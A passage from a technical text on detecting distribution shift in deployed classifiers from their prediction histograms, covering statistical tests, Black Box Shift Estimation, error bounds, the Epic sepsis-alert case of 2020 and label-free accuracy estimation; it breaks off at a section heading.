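A distance of 12% after 10,000 inputs is no evidence of a change with 1,000 classes, but it would be overwhelming evidence with two. Noise is greatest when the classes are equally frequent, so a skewed reference produces less. For small windows, where the approximation is less reliable, *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* (2012) proves an upper limit of ½√(K/n) for K classes, or 15.8% in the last row.

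These figures hold when the reference is known exactly. If it is estimated from m validation predictions, 1/n becomes 1/n + 1/m. With two classes and n = m = 1,000, the expected distance rises from 1.3% to 1.8%.

Chance affects PSI too. With no change in the distribution, the expected PSI is about (K − 1)/n, which is 0.1 for 1,000 classes and 10,000 inputs. Under the rule of thumb, many windows would then count as changed even though the distribution had not.

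#### From an expected distance to a test

An alarm threshold must be higher than the expected distance. With two equal classes and 1,000 inputs, the distance exceeds 3.1% by chance in one window out of 20. Simulation can provide such a threshold for any measure. As du Pisanie and colleagues explain, one can draw many samples of the window's size from the reference shares and compute the distance for each. The 95th percentile of these distances is the threshold for a test at the 5% level.

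The chi-squared test needs no simulation because, if predictions still follow the reference distribution, its statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. When the reference is a sample, the test should compare two rows of counts, one for the reference and one for the window, as Rabanser and colleagues do.

The approximation can be poor when there are few classes. *Zero-disparity Distribution Synthesis* (2025) compared it with the exact distribution for equal classes. The two cumulative curves first came within 0.02 of each other at 1,591 inputs for two classes, 184 for three and 77 for four. With five or more classes, fewer than about five additional inputs per additional class were enough. For two classes, an exact binomial test is easy to run and avoids the approximation.

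Very large windows have the opposite problem, because differences that are usually too small to matter become statistically significant. With a million predictions and two equal classes, a difference of 0.1 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. A sensible alarm therefore requires both a significant result and a distance above a minimum that the team has chosen in advance.

### Black-box shift detection

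Lipton and colleagues turned this comparison into a formal test, black-box shift detection, which uses only a model's outputs. They prove that under label shift, the predicted class distribution changes if and only if the true class shares change. The proof also requires that every target class occurs in the source data and that the confusion matrix is invertible, meaning that no class's pattern of predictions is a mixture of the others'. Under these conditions, testing for a change in the predictions also tests for a change in the unseen labels, even if the model is inaccurate or skewed.

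Without the label-shift assumption, the result holds in only one direction. If the source and target distributions are identical, the predicted class distributions must be too. A real difference between the predicted histograms therefore proves that the inputs have changed in some way, but the histograms can match even when the inputs have changed.

The team tried the test on images of handwritten digits, with 20,000 each for training, validation and testing. They removed some of the fives from the training and validation sets, trained a small network, and compared its predictions on the validation and test sets. The false-alarm rate was correct when they removed nothing. When they removed half the fives, the test detected the change more often than a leading method that compared the images directly, and nearly as often as a test that used the true labels. Training the network for longer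 made detection more reliable.

This is good evidence for label shift, the only kind of change in the experiment. However, the team's choice of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is a little odd. It measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so the result depends on the order of the values. Chi-squared is the more natural choice because the order of class labels is usually arbitrary.

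A detection also leaves open whether the model's errors or the true class frequencies changed, which is a separate question.

### Correlated inputs

The formulas for chance variation assume that inputs are independent, but neighbouring video frames and patches from the same tissue slide are correlated. Rabanser and colleagues left correlated streams as an open problem.

By a standard formula from survey sampling, n inputs in groups of size g carry about as much information as n/(1 + (g − 1)ρ) independent inputs, where ρ is the correlation between predictions within a group. For example, 1,000 patches, 100 from each of ten slides, with a modest correlation of 0.1, carry about as much information as 92 independent patches. The expected distance from chance then rises from 1.3% to 4.2%, so a test that assumed the patches were independent would raise far too many false alarms.

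The simplest fix is to resample whole slides, patients or video clips when simulating the threshold. Another is to compute the distance for many past windows of the same kind and see how unusual the current distance is. This also accounts for regular cycles, as long as a Monday morning is compared with other Monday mornings.

### Repeated tests

Even a valid test will produce false alarms if a team runs it every day. At the 5% level, 30 independent daily tests have a 79% chance of producing at least one, and a year of them produces about 18. Farran (2026) notes in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a team that keeps applying a fixed-sample test to an endless stream will eventually get a false alarm even if the model is stable. If the number of tests is fixed in advance, the team can divide the significance level by that number. Otherwise it needs a sequential test, which remains valid however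 often the team checks the results.

Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, give one that suits predicted classes well. It keeps a running score that starts at 1. When the model predicts class i, the score changes to

new score = old score × [(α_i + S_i) / (A + n)] / q_i

where S_i is the number of earlier predictions of class i, n is the number of all earlier predictions, α_i is a small starting count (1 for each class, say) and A is the sum of the starting counts. The fraction in brackets is the running estimate of the class's share. If that estimate fits the data better than the reference share q_i does, the score tends to grow. If the reference is still correct, the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the team can check it after every input and raise an alarm at 20.

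In a simulation with reference shares of 10%, 40% and 50% and true shares of 10%, 30% and 60%, the evidence stayed past the 5% threshold from the 144th observation on. In the long run, the logarithm of the score grows per input by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new shares from the reference. If the reference shares are equal, that is 0.27 per patch at Hospital 5 and 0.033 at Hospital 4. The logarithm must reach ln 20, or about 3, to trigger an alarm, which takes roughly 11 patches at Hospital 5 and 90 at Hospital 4. A real test would take somewhat longer because it first has to estimate the new shares, and longer still if the patches came from only a few slides.

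The guarantee holds only if the reference shares are exact. Shares estimated from a validation set are always slightly off, and the test will eventually detect any difference, however small. The score also tends to fall during a long stable period, so after a late change it has to recover before it can trigger an alarm.

Changepoint methods deal with the second problem. Evans and G'Sell (2021), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, use the classic CUSUM procedure, which resets the running score to 1 whenever it falls below 1 and then multiplies it by a likelihood ratio for the next input. Their example is a classifier for dengue fever, where an outbreak raises the share of patients who have the disease. If the share rises from 10% to 30%, the ratio for a patient whom the classifier gives probability a is

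(0.3/0.1 − 0.7/0.9) a + 0.7/0.9 ≈ 2.22a + 0.78

The method multiplies the score by 2.8 for a patient with a = 0.9 and by 0.89 for one with a = 0.05. When the new share is unknown, the method averages over a range of candidate shares.

Researchers usually compare such procedures by fixing the average time until a false alarm and measuring how long each takes to detect a real change. In Evans and G'Sell's tests, the procedure based on the classifier's scores outperformed other detection procedures. The formula for the ratio assumes label shift, though, so the procedure might detect a change such as a new scanner late or never.

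### Finding the classes that moved

After an alarm, the next step is to compare each class's count with its expected count. With many classes, some will look unusual by chance, so the significance level for each should be the overall level divided by the number of classes (the Bonferroni correction). Suppose a model with 1,000 equally common classes makes 10,000 predictions. Each class should appear about ten times. At an overall level of 5%, a class would need to appear at least 25 times to count as over-predicted. If "geyser" kept the 25.5% share it had in heavy fog, it would appear 2,550 times.

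Sorting classes by absolute change finds those that account for most of the distance, and sorting by relative change finds rare classes that have doubled or vanished. The histogram doesn't show which classes the members of a vanished class are now assigned to, so someone has to look at the inputs. Rabanser and colleagues choose which inputs to view by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and taking those it most confidently assigns to the target. On the original split of the handwritten digits, many of the selected images were sixes, and the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right compared with those in the test set.

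### Bounds from known class shares

When the true class shares π_i are known, the histogram puts firm limits on the model's performance. Let a_i be the share of all inputs that belong to class i and that the model correctly assigns to it. This cannot exceed the true share π_i, and it cannot exceed the predicted share r_i either. Accuracy is the sum of the a_i, so

accuracy ≤ Σ min(π_i, r_i) = 1 − total variation distance

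which restates the earlier bound: the error rate is at least the total variation distance. Recall for class i is a_i/π_i and is therefore at most r_i/π_i. Precision is a_i/r_i and is at most π_i/r_i. The table applies these limits to the shares that Nielen and colleagues published.

| Target data | Error rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | At least 13.0% | Tumour: at most 74.1% | Normal: at most 79.3% |
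| Hospital 5 | At least 35.4% | Tumour: at most 29.8% | Normal: at most 58.4% |
| Heavy fog | At least 25.3% | No useful limit for geyser | Geyser: at most 0.8% |

At Hospital 5, then, we can tell without checking any individual prediction that over 40% of the patches the network classified as normal were tumours. The limits assume that the network made only the errors needed to produce the histogram, so actual performance could be much worse.

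The limits are exact when π_i describes the same inputs as the histogram. If π_i describes a wider population, the true class shares in the window will vary by chance, and a cautious team would subtract a margin from the error bound to allow for this.

If there is good reason to believe that the true class shares are the same in the target and source data, the target error rate is at least the distance between the model's predicted class distributions on the target and validation data, minus the source error rate. The distance alone is not a lower bound because the validation predictions also contain errors, but the source error rate to subtract is small for an accurate model.

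### Errors that cancel

A histogram that matches the true shares perfectly sets no limit at all. In this invented example, a model classifies 1,000 patches, half of them tumours:

| | Predicted normal | Predicted tumour |
|---|---|---|
| True normal | 300 | 200 |
| True tumour | 200 | 300 |

Suppose a classifier mislabels 200 of the 500 examples in each of two classes. It still predicts each class 500 times, so the total variation distance between the predicted and true class distributions is zero, and no test on the counts would detect a problem. Yet its accuracy is only 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing. With more classes, errors can also cancel in a cycle. If three classes are equal in size and the classifier labels 40% of A as B, 40% of B as C and 40% of C as A, the predicted counts still match the true counts.

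The zero-mean noise in Deng and colleagues' analysis showed that this failure is realistic. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a similar problem in credit scoring, where one customer characteristic shifts towards lower risk and another towards higher risk. The average predicted risk may stay the same, and an analyst who looks only at that average would wrongly conclude that the population was stable.

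The full distribution of the model's probabilities can reveal some of these cases. Zero-mean noise tends to push probabilities towards the middle from both sides, which changes their spread even if their average stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues tested this kind of signal by running a separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each class's probabilities, with a Bonferroni correction. They compared it with a chi-squared test on predicted classes over many simulated shifts, including noise, rotation, adversarial changes and missing classes:

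| Target inputs | Shifts detected from predicted classes | Shifts detected from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 46% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 57% | 79% |

The probabilities clearly detect more. This result applies to whole distributions; the team did not test averaged probabilities. Even the probabilities detected only 10% of weak noise cases with 10,000 inputs.

More sensitive tests also raise more alarms about harmless changes. One of the datasets shows 100 objects from all angles. When the team used views from one half of the rotation as the source and the other half as the target, the tests found a clear shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

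### Newer monitoring methods

To find a more sensitive signal, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) tracks how much each input feature contributes to the predictions. If one feature's influence rises while another's falls, the predictions can stay the same, and a histogram of them would miss the change. In tests on tabular data, this signal responded better to changes in model behaviour than methods that compare distributions directly. It doesn't need labels, but it requires calculating the feature contributions for every prediction and is less developed for images and text.

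Other methods try to raise an alarm only when a change does harm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether the model's average loss has risen too far above its normal level, so a change that leaves performance intact should not trigger an alarm. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) addresses the same problem for models that keep updating after deployment. It builds on an earlier method that needs a stream of labelled inputs to maintain a lower bound on the running loss, which remains valid each time it is checked.

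*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the true errors with estimated ones and calibrates the alarm threshold to allow for imperfect estimates. In experiments on real data, the method kept false alarms under control across several kinds of shift. How well it detects harm still depends on how closely the estimates follow the true errors after a shift. Other methods that estimate accuracy without labels share this weakness.

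*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines two running tests, each with a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. One uses only the inputs, and the other also uses labels to measure how unusual each input and label are together. The paper's example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If the patients become somewhat younger, the input test detects the change and the second test adjusts, so neither raises an alarm. If a new microbe is especially dangerous to children, the inputs look the same as before but the labels don't fit the predictions, so the second test raises the alarm.

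Without labels, no version of the histogram check could detect that last change, because the same patients would arrive and the model would give the same predictions, even though more of those predictions would be wrong.

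## Telling model error from a real change in class frequencies

When a tissue model's predicted tumour share falls from 50% to 15% at a new hospital, either the patches contain less tumour or the model is missing tumours, as happened at Hospital 5.

Mistaking a real change in class frequencies for model error, or the reverse, can lead to many wrong predictions. If 11% of the patches are truly tumour and the team lowers the threshold until the model predicts tumour for 50% of them, at least 39% of the predictions will be wrong. If half the patches are tumour and the team leaves the threshold alone, at least 35% will be wrong.

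### More unknowns than measurements

With two classes, the histogram gives one number, the predicted tumour share, which depends on three unknowns: the true tumour share and the model's recall for each class on the target data. With ten classes, it gives nine independent numbers that depend on 99 unknowns. More unlabelled inputs make these numbers more precise but don't add new ones.

Telling model error from a real change in class frequencies requires an assumption, and the conclusion depends on which one the team picks. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) formalizes this. If the inputs within each class stay the same, any change in the overall mix of inputs must come from the class shares. If that mix stays the same instead, a departure from the old data must come from a change in p(y|x), which the paper calls concept shift.

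The name "label-shift test" can be misleading. Evans and G'Sell point out that Rabanser and colleagues recommend such tests for detecting change in general, even when the label-shift assumption fails.

### Black Box Shift Estimation

Lipton and colleagues fill the gap by assuming label shift. Error rates within each class then stay the same, so their method, Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), can use the source confusion matrix C_S for the target. The team measures C_S on held-out labelled source data, counts the predicted shares r on unlabelled target data, and solves r = C_S π for the true shares:

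π = C_S⁻¹ r

With two classes this becomes

estimated tumour share = (r − f) / (t − f)

where r is the predicted tumour share, t is the recall for tumours and f is the share of normal patches that the model wrongly labels tumour. Subtracting f removes the false alarms that the model would raise if there were no tumours at all. The denominator is the amount by which the predicted share would rise if the true share went from 0% to 100%.

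The same correction produced the 2.4% prevalence in the HIV example. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had published a version of it in 1966. The correction also fits Lipton and colleagues' suspicion about the pneumonia model. Suppose that in August the model found half of all cases and raised one false alarm for each case it missed, so its predicted rate matched the true rate of 0.1%. If it then predicts 5% in January, the corrected estimate is 9.9%.

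Like black-box shift detection, BBSE requires source examples of every target class and an invertible confusion matrix. If the target contains a new class, the estimate divides that class's share among the old classes.

#### Why a nearly singular matrix is a problem

When the matrix is invertible but nearly singular, small errors in r can still cause large errors in the estimate. The two-class formula divides any error in r by t − f, which approaches zero as the model approaches guessing. The table shows the effect for 1,000 independent target inputs and a true tumour share of 11.1%, assuming the source recalls are known exactly.

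| Source recall on both classes | Errors in r multiplied by | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.1 | 1.3 points |
| 75% | 2 | 2.9 points |
| 55% | 10 | 15.8 points |

In practice the recalls are also estimates, made from labelled source data, so more target data doesn't reduce their error. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, derive a formula for the error that remains. With 300 labelled source patches, half from each class, the 95% model's estimate would have a standard error of 1.8 points even with unlimited target patches.

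A model with many classes may never predict a rare one. Its confusion matrix then has a row of zeros and no inverse. Lipton and colleagues suggest replacing the counts with average probabilities, or merging classes that the model can't separate. They also check the matrix's smallest singular value, which is near zero when the model barely distinguishes some combination of classes. Their algorithm makes no correction if this value is below a chosen limit. Because their matrix holds joint frequencies, a class that is rare in the source data lowers the value even for a perfect model. They therefore recommend collecting equal numbers of each class for labelling where possible.

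Lipton and colleagues tested BBSE on handwritten digits, resampled so that only the class shares changed. Its error fell faster with more data than that of an older kernel method. Vaz and colleagues resampled five datasets, including spam and breast-cancer data. The corrected estimates generally beat plain counting, and versions based on probabilities beat versions based on decisions in nearly every setting. Resampling by class guarantees that the label-shift assumption holds, so neither set of experiments covers a new scanner or stain.

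### What the estimate gives at Hospital 5

Take an illustrative model with 95% recall on both classes at the source. If it predicts tumour for 15% of the target patches, BBSE gives

(0.15 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 11.1%

Hospital 5 had exactly this predicted share, and its true share was 50.4%. The 95% is a round number. Using the real network's balanced accuracy at the source, 98.9%, gives an estimate of 14.2%, so a better source model hardly improves it. The network predicted 37.2% tumour for Hospital 4, where the 95% model's estimate would be 35.8% and the true share was 50.2%.

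The usual error bars don't reveal a false assumption, because they account only for sampling noise. With 1,000 independent target patches and known source recalls, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 8.7% to 13.6%. If the team then adjusted the model's predictions to an 11% tumour rate, the model would find even fewer tumours.

#### When the estimate is impossible

If the same model predicted tumour for only 2% of patches, the estimated tumour share would be (0.02 − 0.05) / 0.90 = −3.3%, which is impossible. Under label shift, the model should label 5% of patches as tumour even when every patch is normal, so a rate of 2% rules out label shift unless the gap is due to chance.

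Whether a low count of predicted tumours is evidence of model error depends on the sample size. With 1,000 independent patches, all normal, a model with a 5% false-positive rate should predict about 50 tumours, and 20 would be more than four standard deviations too few. With 100 patches, it should predict about five, but it would predict two or fewer about 12% of the time by chance. The 5% rate is also estimated from a finite validation set, so a careful test has to allow for error in that estimate.

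Lipton and colleagues set negative class weights to zero before retraining a classifier, and Vaz and colleagues move impossible estimates to the nearest valid value. Both steps make sense for estimation, but they hide the impossible values, which are a warning sign, so an auditor should look at the raw estimate first.

If a two-class model has 95% recall on each class, any predicted share between 5% and 95% corresponds to some possible true share, so checking whether one exists can't distinguish model error from a real change in class frequencies. Improving the model makes this check weaker, because at 99% recall only predicted shares below 1% or above 99% contradict label shift. Having more classes helps because fewer predicted histograms are consistent with label shift. For example, if ten classes each have 90% recall and the errors fall evenly on the other nine, only about a third of all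 possible histograms correspond to non-negative true shares for all ten classes.

### Testing the assumption with whole score distributions

The model's scores hold more information than its decisions, and Vaz and colleagues use them to test the assumption itself. If the scores within each class have the same distribution as before, the distribution of all target scores must be a mixture of the two source distributions:

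F_target = p F_tumour + (1 − p) F_normal

for some p between 0 and 1. The test finds the p that brings the mixture closest to the target scores, and the distance that remains is the test statistic. To get a p-value, the team simulates many datasets in which the assumption holds, using smoothed versions of the source distributions and the estimated tumour share. It then counts how often the simulated distance is at least as large as the real one.

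In the earlier example of a common offset, a new scanner raised the share of positive predictions to 84.3%. BBSE would estimate that 100.2% of the inputs were positive, which is too close to 100% for any realistic sample to refute label shift. But if every input were positive, the scores should average 1, as they did for positives at the source, and they average 1.5. The closest mixture differs from the target's cumulative distribution by up to 22 percentage points, which a test on 1,000 target scores would easily detect.

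The test requires less than full label shift, since only the distribution of scores within each class has to stay the same. This is a strength, because a new stain that changed the images but not the scores would not harm BBSE either.

#### Why passing is weak evidence

Vaz and colleagues also describe how the test can pass when the assumption is false. In one of their simulations, source scores are centred on 0 for negatives and 2 for positives. In the target, 60% of inputs are positive and their scores stay centred on 2, but the simulation varies the centre of the negatives' scores. The test has high power for most positions of that centre. Its power drops when the centre also reaches 2, because the target scores then match those of a population of only positives. The test would pass, and the estimated share of positives would be 100%.

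Something similar could happen with tissue. Suppose half the patches are tumour, and a new stain makes 78% of the tumour patches score like typical normal patches while the other 22% keep their old scores. The scores would then be distributed as if only 11% of the patches were tumour, and even unlimited unlabelled data would not reveal the difference. This resembles the merging of clusters that Nielen and colleagues describe, so the test may be weakest for the kind of error that probably occurred at Hospital 5.

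Comparing richer features makes such a coincidence less likely. Lipton and colleagues propose weighting the source examples by the estimated class ratios and then checking whether their average features match the target's. This check would detect a change in stain colour, but it would do so even when the change doesn't affect the predictions. The team would therefore reject label shift more often, sometimes without a reason to distrust the estimate. A rejection also doesn't establish that the class shares stayed the same, because the shares and the appearance of each class may both have changed.

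### Newer estimators

Recent work mostly makes the estimates more stable when label shift holds. Inverting the confusion matrix amplifies noise, which is worst when a team estimates each column from a few hundred examples or fewer. *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) addresses this by treating both the confusion matrix and the target shares as uncertain. It also links similar classes, such as cars and buses, so that data from one can inform the estimates for a rarer one. It gives a credible interval for each share that reflects the limited data from both source and target.

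Kimura proves that the estimates converge on the true shares as the data grow, but the proof assumes the source confusion matrix still applies. At Hospital 5, more data would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

*Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2026) allows for some departures from the label shift assumption. It analyses maximum-likelihood estimation, which chooses the class shares that make the observed target data most probable. Lecestre proves that a small share of outliers, or of inputs from outside the known classes, can cause only limited error in the estimate, and that this error depends on how many there are, not on what they look like. The remaining inputs must still follow label shift, and no class's distribution of inputs may be a mixture of the others'. This result would help with a few smudged slides, but in the staining example 39% of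 all patches changed their scores, which is far more than a small share.

### Evidence from outside the predictions

Unlabelled predictions often aren't enough to tell model error from a real change in class frequencies, so a team needs other information. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives hospitals a checklist of possible causes, including new scanners and laboratory tests, software updates that redefine a variable, new diagnostic codes, changes in disease incidence, seasonal patterns and entirely new diseases. The team then has to test any explanation the checklist suggests.

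Independent prevalence data, such as pathology reports or laboratory-confirmed cases, can show whether the true class shares changed. If the tumour share in the new hospital's reports is near 50%, an estimate of 11% is wrong. The data have to cover the same inputs as the estimate and use the same definition of the class. For instance, a rate per patient is a poor guide to the share of tissue patches that contain tumour.

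If the predicted share of a class jumps on the day a laboratory changes its stain, the new stain is probably the cause, especially if sites that kept the old stain show no jump. An epidemic would normally build up over days or weeks and affect neighbouring sites too. Timing can be misleading when several things change together, for example when a new scanner arrives with a new clinic that treats different patients.

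**Known cases in the new pipeline.** A team can rescan slides that already have a diagnosis and compare the predictions on the old and new scans. The true classes haven't changed, so any change in the predictions comes from the new equipment. With 20 known tumour patches, the illustrative model should find about 19. A model with the recall seen at Hospital 5, at most 29.8%, would find about six at most. This is probably the cleanest check when the physical sample still exists, but it can't be used for data such as last year's patient-monitor readings, which can't be taken again with a new monitor.

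A few target labels can help distinguish model error from a real change in class frequencies. If label shift holds, 0.7% of the patches that the illustrative model predicts to be normal should be tumours. At Hospital 5, at least 41.6% were. If a pathologist examined ten such patches, chosen at random from different slides, the chance of finding two or more tumours would be about 0.2% under label shift and about 96% at the Hospital 5 rate.

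New labels are best used to check the BBSE estimate before being combined with it. Vaz and colleagues propose a weighted average that gives more weight to whichever estimate has the smaller expected error, and it worked well in their tests with 10 to 50 target labels. But the expected error of the BBSE estimate is calculated on the assumption that the scores within each class have not changed. Suppose 25 of 50 labelled patches at Hospital 5 were tumours, and the BBSE estimate of 11.1% rested on 300 source labels. The formula would give the BBSE estimate 94% of the weight, for a combined tumour share of 13.4%. That average would hide the gap between 50% and 11.1%, which is far too large to be due to chance.

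If labels arrive one at a time, *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) offers a sequential way to check whether they support a correction the team has already specified, perhaps from domain knowledge. The method doesn't estimate the size of the shift, and the paper recommends BBSE for that.

### Sepsis alerts in early 2020

The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used model from the software company Epic, shows how hard it can be to tell model error from a real change in class frequencies. It estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from hospital records, on a scale from 0 to 100. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case, using an alert threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day.

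| Days after first case (start of week) | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. Finlayson and colleagues later called the alerts "spurious" and attributed them to dataset shift, arguing that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, but their letter contains no accuracy figures. Wong and colleagues, who did not evaluate accuracy either, were more cautious and noted that cancelled elective surgery and sicker remaining patients could explain the higher share. Karandeep Singh, who led the hospital committee responsible for the model, was an author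 of both papers. He offers both explanations in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

The table gives a rough limit on how much of the rise the cancellations can explain. If none of the patients missing from the count would have had an alert, and nothing else had changed, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have given a share of 14.4%. The actual share was 20.5%, so the drop in patients can explain less than half of the rise. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients, sicker patients or a change in the model's errors.

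The cancellations can also change the mix of patients within a class, which is different from both model error and a change in class frequencies. People in hospital for elective surgery mostly don't have sepsis and probably have low scores. With fewer of them, the remaining patients who don't have sepsis are sicker on average, and a larger share of them trigger false alarms. The model would still give any individual patient the same score, but its false-positive rate rises and the label shift assumption no longer holds.

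#### Evidence on the true rate of sepsis

Data from one of the four health systems suggest that part of the rise was real. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) examined records from five Mass General Brigham hospitals. Between March and May 2020, 1,469 of 29,615 admissions (5.0%) involved sepsis from COVID-19, which had not been present there a few months earlier. Another 2,204 (7.4%) involved presumed bacterial sepsis.

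The study has no pre-pandemic baseline, but total sepsis would have risen unless bacterial sepsis fell by 40%. Over the whole study, which ran to November 2022, patients with COVID-19 sepsis stayed in hospital for a median of ten days, compared with three for patients without sepsis, so they made up a larger share of the patients in hospital on a given day than of admissions.

Whether a sepsis alert for a patient with COVID-19 was correct depends on the definition of sepsis. Shappell and colleagues point out that consensus definitions cover any infection, although many clinicians think mainly of bacteria. Many of the extra alerts could have been right under the broad definition, but most alerts for patients who had only COVID-19 were errors under the narrow one. The same predictions could therefore reflect a real change in class frequencies or a failing model, depending on what the hospital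 wanted the model to find.

#### Evidence on the model's errors

*Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023) later measured the model's accuracy on 60,507 admissions to five North Carolina hospitals between June 2019 and December 2020. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 92% of admissions with sepsis and 38% of those without. Only 2.7% of admissions involved sepsis, so about 94% of the flagged admissions were false alarms. Because most patients didn't have sepsis, a modest rise in the false-positive rate could add more alerts than a large rise in sepsis. But the main results pool the months before and during the pandemic, so they don't show whether the false-positive rate changed.

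The confusion matrix and the histogram in BBSE have to use the same unit, so these error rates cannot be combined with the alert shares from Wong and colleagues. Schertz and colleagues counted whether a patient reached the threshold at any time during a stay, while Wong and colleagues counted alerts per day. For the 9% before the pandemic, combining them would give an estimated sepsis rate of (0.09 − 0.38) / (0.92 − 0.38) = −54%. This negative rate does not refute label shift, because the two inputs use different units.

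The share of patients with alerts stayed at 9% or 10% for eight weeks, then rose over the month after each system's first COVID-19 case, which makes a software update an unlikely cause. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* also describes the first version of the model as a regression with fixed coefficients, so the formula itself did not drift. But the timing rules out little else, because the cancellations and the COVID-19 patients came in the same few weeks and their effects are hard to separate.

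In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which is trained on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluates it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and still finds many false alarms and accuracy that varies widely between institutions.

Michigan's decision to pause the alerts was defensible whatever had caused them, because nurses could not act on so many. Deciding whether to recalibrate the model would have required more evidence. Clinicians could have gathered it by reviewing the records of randomly chosen patients from February and April 2020, with and without alerts, using the same definition of sepsis for both months.

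## Estimating accuracy without labels when predictions are skewed

A team needs to know how often a model is now wrong, even if it can't tell why the model's predictions have changed. The histogram of predicted classes gives only a lower bound on the error rate, and only when the true class shares are known. Several methods estimate the error rate from the model's probabilities.

### Average and thresholded confidence

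The simplest method estimates accuracy as the average probability that the model gives to its top class. The estimate is correct when the model is calibrated on the target data, meaning that predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proves the same identity for each predicted class separately, so the average confidence of the "normal" predictions would equal their precision. The paper also notes that a calibration fitted on older labelled data may not hold after the inputs change.

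Average thresholded confidence uses the probabilities only to rank predictions. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of validation inputs below it equals the validation error rate. For a model with 5% validation error, the threshold is the 5th percentile of validation confidence. If 12% of target inputs fall below it, the estimated error rate is 12%. This protects against probabilities that are uniformly too high or too low, but it still assumes that low confidence is related to errors in the same way on target data as on validation data.

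Both methods fail when every score shifts by the same amount. In the earlier example, a new scanner added 1.5 to every score and raised the share of positive predictions from 50% to 84.3%. Suppose the model was perfectly calibrated on the source data.

| Error rate | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| True | 15.9% | 34.9% |
| Estimated from average confidence | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Estimated from thresholded confidence | 15.9% | 12.0% |

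The true error rate more than doubled, but both estimates of it fell. The offset moved most inputs further from the decision boundary, so the model became more confident on average, including about many negatives that it now classified as positive.

Lu and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. On CIFAR-10-C and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100-C, the gap between predicted and true class shares correlated strongly with the error of the average-confidence estimate. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because the true error rate can't be lower than the gap. If the gap is 30 points and the estimated error is 10%, the estimate is at least 20 points too low. Average confidence is still least reliable when the predictions are most skewed.

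### Confidence Optimal Transport

Lu and colleagues respond by asking how well the model's probabilities fit a set of labels with the right class shares. The true target shares are unknown, so they use the source shares. Their method, Confidence Optimal Transport (COT), works as follows for n target inputs:

1. Collect the model's probabilities for each input.
2. Create n labels in the same proportions as the source classes.
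3. Set the cost of pairing an input with a label to one minus the probability that the model gave that class.
4. Pair every input with exactly one label so that the total cost is as low as possible.
5. Take the average cost as the estimated error rate.

For example, if the source data was half normal and half tumour, the method assigns two "normal" labels and two "tumour" labels to four tissue patches.

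| Patch | Probability of normal | Cost of "normal" | Cost of "tumour" | Label in the cheapest pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | Normal |
| B | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Normal |
| C | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Tumour |
| D | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Tumour |

The model predicts "normal" for all four patches. Its average confidence is 80%, so the first method estimates an error rate of 20%. The pairing with the smallest average mismatch assigns the tumour labels to C and D, the two patches the model rates least likely to be normal, and gives an estimate of (0.05 + 0.15 + 0.80 + 0.60)/4 = 40%. If two of the patches are tumours, the true error rate is 50%.

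The pairing is only a device for computing an average. It doesn't have to identify the right patches, and here the estimate would be the same if A and B were the tumours. (Using such a pairing to change the predictions themselves is a separate technique, covered later.)

#### Why the estimate is never below average confidence

For any input, the label closest to the model's output is the predicted class, at a distance of one minus the model's confidence. If every input received its predicted class, the average distance would equal the error rate estimated from average confidence. Fixing the number of labels from each class can raise this average but never lower it, so the resulting error estimate is at least as high. The two estimates are equal when the predicted class shares already match the source shares.

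#### The guarantee when class shares are unchanged

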